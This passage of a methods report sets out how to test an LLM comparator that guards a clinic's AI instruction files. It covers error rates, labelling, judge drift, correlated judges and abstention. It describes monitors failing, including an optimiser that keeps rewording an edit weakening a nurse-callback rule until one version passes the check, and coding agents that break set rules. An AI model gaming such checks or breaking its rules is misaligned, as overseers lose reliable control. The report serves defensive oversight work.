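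Planted edits are cleaner than the ones people make at work, so the test needs real edits too. The fairest sample is the next few hundred edits in order, because the ones colleagues remember are probably unusual. If most of the sampled edits are harmless, they give a good estimate of the false alarm rate but a poor estimate of the miss rate. If 2% of real edits change a priority, someone would have to read about 2,950 to find 59 that do.

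At least two people should label every edit independently, without seeing the comparator's verdict or knowing which edits are planted. A labeller who has just read "same" next to candidate D is more likely to overlook "where practical". The clinic should publish how often the labellers disagreed before they agreed on final labels.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, reports its labels well. Three people labelled 200 responses and all agreed on 91.5% of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.865. The automated judge differed from their majority on four responses, all false alarms. It missed none of the roughly 64 real abstentions (about 32% of the responses), but a sample that small is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.6%.

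Disagreement between labellers also limits what a test can show. If two careful labellers differ on one edit in ten, their labels can't prove that a comparator is wrong only 2% of the time. Disputed edits, such as removing "only" from "You handle bookings only", should have their own line in the results.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose that 20 of the clinic's next 1,000 edits change a priority, and that its comparator has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. These are the expected results:

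| | Flagged as "changed" | Passed as "same" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 priority changes | 18 | 2 |
| 980 harmless edits | 49 | 931 |

The comparator raises 67 alarms, of which 18 (about 27%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is 94.9%, but a comparator that always output "same" would be 98% accurate and would detect no changes.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the changes are, as with Anand's claims about code. In the published counts, the changes make up between 0.1% and 39% of real edits. With the same error rates, about 2% of alarms would be correct at the low end of that range and about 92% at the high end.

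An average miss rate can also hide a complete failure on one type of edit. If a test has 90 edits that delete a rule and 10 that slightly widen the scope, a comparator that catches every deletion but no widening has a 10% miss rate, the same as in the table. If the clinic's editors rarely delete rules but often add topics, that comparator will miss nearly every real change. The results should therefore list misses and false alarms separately for each type of edit.

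*A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues formally for keeping the two kinds of error separate. It scores a judge on how steady the judge is when an edit preserves the meaning and how reliably the judge responds when a small edit changes it. The paper proves that neither score determines the other, and that a high response rate can't be interpreted without the steadiness score. Any single number that combines the two scores loses a comparison that someone may need.

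### How many planted edits are enough

The earlier formula for the highest failure rate that a perfect test leaves open also gives the number of edits that a test needs. To claim with 95% confidence that a comparator's miss rate is below *m*, the clinic needs it to catch every one of *n* independent edits, where

> *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 edits with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If the comparator misses even one of the 59, the test no longer supports the 5% claim. A test that allows for one miss needs 93 edits.

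These numbers apply to each type of edit separately, so the seven types in the earlier list would need 413 planted edits in total to support a 5% limit for every type, and 2,093 to support a 1% limit. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on harmless edits.

The formula also assumes that the edits are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't make success on the next more likely. Near-copies break this assumption. For example, all 59 edits could be rewordings of "once the schedule is secured", such as "once the diary is full" or "once the morning slots are taken". A comparator that judges one of these correctly will probably judge them all correctly, so 59 successes would be little more evidence of reliability than one.

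Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

> *n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors. Suppose the clinic writes 60 edits by making ten versions of each of six ideas, and the errors within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5. Each group is then worth about 1.8 independent edits, and the whole set about 11. Catching all 60 would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 24%, not 5%. The clinic can get more independent edits by varying the rule, the type of change, the surrounding text and the person or model that writes it.

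### Whether the verdict stays the same

A comparator should give the same verdict on a pair of texts every time it runs, whichever text comes first. The easiest check is to run it repeatedly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

Repeats also show how many votes a stable majority needs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts each of 29 questions to two judges 50 times, then draws smaller samples from those runs to see how many votes the majority needs to settle. The clinic could copy this design. A stable majority can still be wrong, as with Kikuta's judge.

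Swapping the two texts should not change a verdict of "same" or "changed", but it should turn "widened" into "narrowed". The swap is especially useful for testing whether a comparator detects deletions. When candidate E is in the reference position, the approved nurse rule looks like an addition, and the models Fu and colleagues tested found additions much more easily than deletions. A comparator that flags E only after the swap probably has trouble noticing missing text.

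The comparator's own prompt is an instruction text as well, so small edits to it can change the results. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu treats prompt edits as configuration drift, meaning changes to a system's settings that can break things even when they look harmless. One comparison kept eight outputs from Google's Gemini exactly as they were and changed only the prompt of the judge, which was ChatGPT:

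| Version of the judge's prompt | Outputs that failed the format check | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

Eight outputs and one judge are enough to show that such a jump is possible, but not how common such jumps are. Zhu recommends fixing the versions of the prompt and the judge, and never combining scores from different versions. Edits should go to a small part of the system first, with agreed conditions for reverting them. For the clinic, this means a result from one comparator prompt doesn't carry over to a reworded one. The reliability test should include several rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning, and report the worst result along with the average.

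A new model version needs another test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) advises running the new judge on a frozen set of labelled examples from the same field before it scores anything important. If every edit's risk score has risen by the same amount, the clinic can adjust its threshold. If candidate C used to score above candidate A and now scores below it, no adjustment will restore the old order, so the clinic has to score the earlier edits again. If A, B and C all get the same score, the clinic shouldn't use the new model.

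Providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation results, checks for this by recording the judge's identity, average scores and alert rate after every run and comparing them with earlier runs. If a comparator that normally flags 7% of edits suddenly flags 15%, the clinic should investigate, though the editors may have changed rather than the model. Rerunning the frozen set helps to show which changed. The clinic can also practise detecting judge drift by causing it on purpose, as *Who Drifted* (2026) does by substituting a smaller model or a harsher scoring prompt.

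### A fixed judge and changing agents

A frozen set of examples can show that a judge hasn't changed, but the judge may still do worse on new material. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured this with language models that judge whether a coding agent has solved a software problem. Their task is related to a comparator's, but they read program code rather than instructions.

Li collected the solutions that 35 versions of a simple coding agent produced for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed code change, and Li used the projects' own tests to determine whether each change was correct. Li had planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped responding partway through, so the main analysis uses GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

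For a typical agent, the judges accepted between 40% and 66% of the failed solutions, depending on the judge. On the same problems, they accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The pattern appeared again in eight configurations of a different coding agent, though on the same 250 problems.

Li had also chosen 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In 32 of them, the judge's errors distorted the difference between the old and new versions by a detectable amount. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a significant improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. Correcting the judge with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

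Two of Li's predictions failed. Li expected judges to accept more failed solutions if they saw the agent's own closing message, and tested this by randomly showing them that message, a message about a different problem, or no message. The agent's own message changed acceptance of failed solutions by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and the adjusted *p*-value was 1.0 for all three judges. This makes a large average effect unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one.

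The other prediction came from earlier data on web agents, where judges were more likely to accept a failure if other agents had solved the same task. The coding problems showed the opposite pattern. Judges accepted failed solutions 38 to 48 points less often when all the other agents had solved the problem than when none had. A plausible explanation that fits one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

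Software tests are an imperfect answer key because they sometimes reject correct solutions. Li prepared 489 solutions for two human reviewers to label, but they had not labelled any when the paper appeared. Li also resubmitted 100 solutions unchanged to the judges and got the same verdict 86% to 91% of the time, but could not tell whether the differences came from random variation or from changes by the providers.

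If instruction edits behave in the same way, a more capable editing model will write bad edits that look more convincing, and a comparator tested on an older model's edits will miss more of them. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to label a fresh sample whenever the clinic starts using a different editor. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) check a judge's calibration on a small labelled sample from each new setting. If the calibration no longer fits, they recalibrate or decline to report absolute scores. Their trusted labels came from GPT-5, however, so their experiment doesn't show that the judge agrees with people.

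### When a judge answers a different question

Li also compared two customer service agents. In the retail tasks, one agent did 9 points worse according to the final state of the shop's database, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better. GPT-6 Sol had been prompted to judge whether the agent followed the shop's policy, which includes a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The agent that did better on the database check constantly broke that rule, which the check did not cover. GPT-6 Sol may have judged policy compliance correctly, even though its ratings were a poor substitute for the database check. The clinic can avoid this kind of mismatch by giving its labellers and its comparator the same written definition of a priority change.

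A mismatch also complicates a finding by Saebo and colleagues, who report that pattern matching was more reliable than a model judge at detecting when coding agents broke a rule. Their program searched the agent's code for fixed text, such as the command that rechecks a user's login. This worked because they had designed each rule so that the agent had to choose between two options a program could recognise. They don't publish error rates for either method.

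The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had the harder task of deciding whether the agent had broken the rule with clear intent, with separate labels for inability and for unclear cases. In some runs without any pressure on the agent, the program found violations that the judge didn't consider deliberate. Both could be correct. The result supports using a program when a fixed pattern is enough to decide whether a rule was broken, but it doesn't show that pattern matching is better at comparing meanings.

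The clinic could have a program check that the approved sentence about the nurse still appears word for word. That would catch B, D and E every time, but it has the same weaknesses as a hash of frozen safety text, so it can only supplement a prompt-based comparator.

### Several judges with the same blind spots

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much taking a vote among several of them can reduce errors. If three comparators each missed 10% of priority changes independently, all three would miss the same change only once in 1,000, but shared mistakes make this more frequent.

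*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which usually means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is fairly close to checking whether a new rule still means the same as the old one. The correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the effective sample size formula the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one dataset and clearly beat it on the other two.

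Using more accurate models doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised that number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel.

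Changing only the prompt may add even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues didn't find the same family pattern on their main dataset, so using different providers is sensible but doesn't guarantee that errors will be less correlated.

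For the clinic, suppose a second comparator has the same error rates as the first, and an edit goes to a person if either one flags it. If each misses a share *m* of the changes and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

> *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.56, the chance that both comparators miss a change is about 6%, compared with 1% if they were independent. The pair would catch 18.8 of the 20 changes on average, instead of 18 with one comparator. If false alarms are equally correlated, the pair would raise about 69 of them instead of 49. Adding 20 false alarms to catch less than one more change is a poor trade, though it may be worthwhile for a rule that protects patients.

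The voting rule also has to suit the judges' errors. With the customer service agents, Li found that requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation removed the detectable bias between agents. On the coding problems, the judges erred in the same direction, and a majority vote didn't remove the bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on a small set of trusted examples before applying it to new ones. A different kind of check, such as the search for the approved sentence, probably shares fewer of a language model's errors than a second language model would.

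### When the comparator should decline to answer

A comparator can also refer an edit to a person instead of giving a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes how to set the cutoff for a model that grades answers. The method measures the judge's uncertainty on human-labeled examples and finds a cutoff that, with high confidence, keeps the error rate among the verdicts it gives below a chosen limit. The remaining cases go to human review, which the study didn't carry out. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for judges that compare two responses, and measures uncertainty using both orders of the pair.

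The model's own stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a threshold. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), one baseline used GPT-4's confidence directly, with a target of 85% agreement with people. It missed that target in every run on two of the four datasets.

A clinic that borrows one of these methods should limit the share of real priority changes that pass without a person reading them, rather than the share of all verdicts that are wrong. If 2% of edits change a priority, a comparator that always answers "same" is wrong 2% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit on wrong verdicts without ever referring an edit to a person. The methods' guarantees also depend on new edits resembling the labelled ones, so they weaken after a change of editor or a rewrite of the instructions.

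Unexpected new instruction files should go to a person however confident the comparator is. So should some edits, such as those with a link the comparator can't open and those where the verdict changes when the order of the two texts is swapped. The clinic should report how many edits it refers to a person, because a comparator that refers every difficult case can have a very low error rate without saving anyone any work.

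### Advising a reviewer or approving alone

The evidence needed to show that a comparator is reliable depends on what happens after it outputs "same". If a person reads every edit anyway, a miss does little harm and false alarms are the main concern. In the example with 1,000 edits, the reviewer gets 67 warnings, of which 49 are false. That is tolerable if each warning quotes the two sentences that differ and takes a minute to check.

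A comparator that approves edits on its own needs a much lower miss rate, because nobody reads the edits it passes. With a 10% miss rate, two priority changes in every 1,000 edits would reach patients. A 1% rate would reduce that to one in every 5,000 edits, but supporting a 1% rate takes at least 299 independent planted edits of each type.

| | Advises a reviewer | Approves alone |
|---|---|---|
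| What a "same" verdict leads to | A person still reads the edit | The edit goes live |
| Error that matters most | False alarms | Misses |
| Planted edits of each type, with no misses | About 59 | At least 299 |
| Edits that the comparator can't settle | Marked for closer reading | Blocked until a person decides |
| After a new model or prompt | Retest soon | Stop approving until it passes again |

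The limits in the table are judgements, not published standards. A clinic might accept a higher miss rate for rules about opening hours than for the nurse rule.

A comparator meant only to advise reviewers can end up approving edits in practice, without anyone deciding that it should. Yang and colleagues found that most edits to instruction files get no substantive review even without a comparator, and a verdict of "same" is unlikely to make people read more closely. The clinic can check whether reviewers are relying on the comparator by occasionally planting a bad edit that it is known to pass and seeing whether the reviewer catches it, as long as someone removes the edit before it goes live.

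Automatic editors raise the standard further because they can try again. Suppose an optimiser keeps proposing versions of an edit that weakens the nurse rule, since filling slots improves its score. If the comparator misses each version independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

At a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of ten independent versions of an edit gets past the comparator is almost 10%. Versions of one edit aren't independent, but an optimiser that learns from rejections could do better than chance. A comparator inside an optimisation loop should therefore be tested against an editor that sees its verdicts and keeps revising. The loop should also limit the number of attempts and send repeated rejections to a person.

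### Results that would count against a comparator

Good scores on obvious edits are weak evidence that a comparator is reliable, and a sharp drop on subtle edits is evidence against it. A model that catches a deleted rule but misses a change from "must" to "should" is detecting large changes in the text. A crude baseline, such as a count of changed words, can reveal this. If the baseline does nearly as well as the comparator, either the test is too easy or the comparator is doing little more than counting. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, programs that read only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

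A comparator can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. If a candidate delays the nurse and updates a telephone number, a comparator that answers "changed" and quotes the telephone number has missed the priority change. Testers should score the quoted sentence separately from the verdict and count this as a miss.

The most serious failure would be a drop in accuracy on texts written after the clinic tuned the comparator. Suppose the clinic adjusts the prompt on edits from the spring until the miss rate is 3%, but the comparator then misses 20% of the edits planted in new instructions in the autumn. The 3% measured how well the prompt fitted the spring edits. The later test should use new instructions, new authors and, if possible, a different editing model. Once the clinic revises the prompt in response to the autumn failures, those edits become tuning material too, so the next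 test needs new ones.
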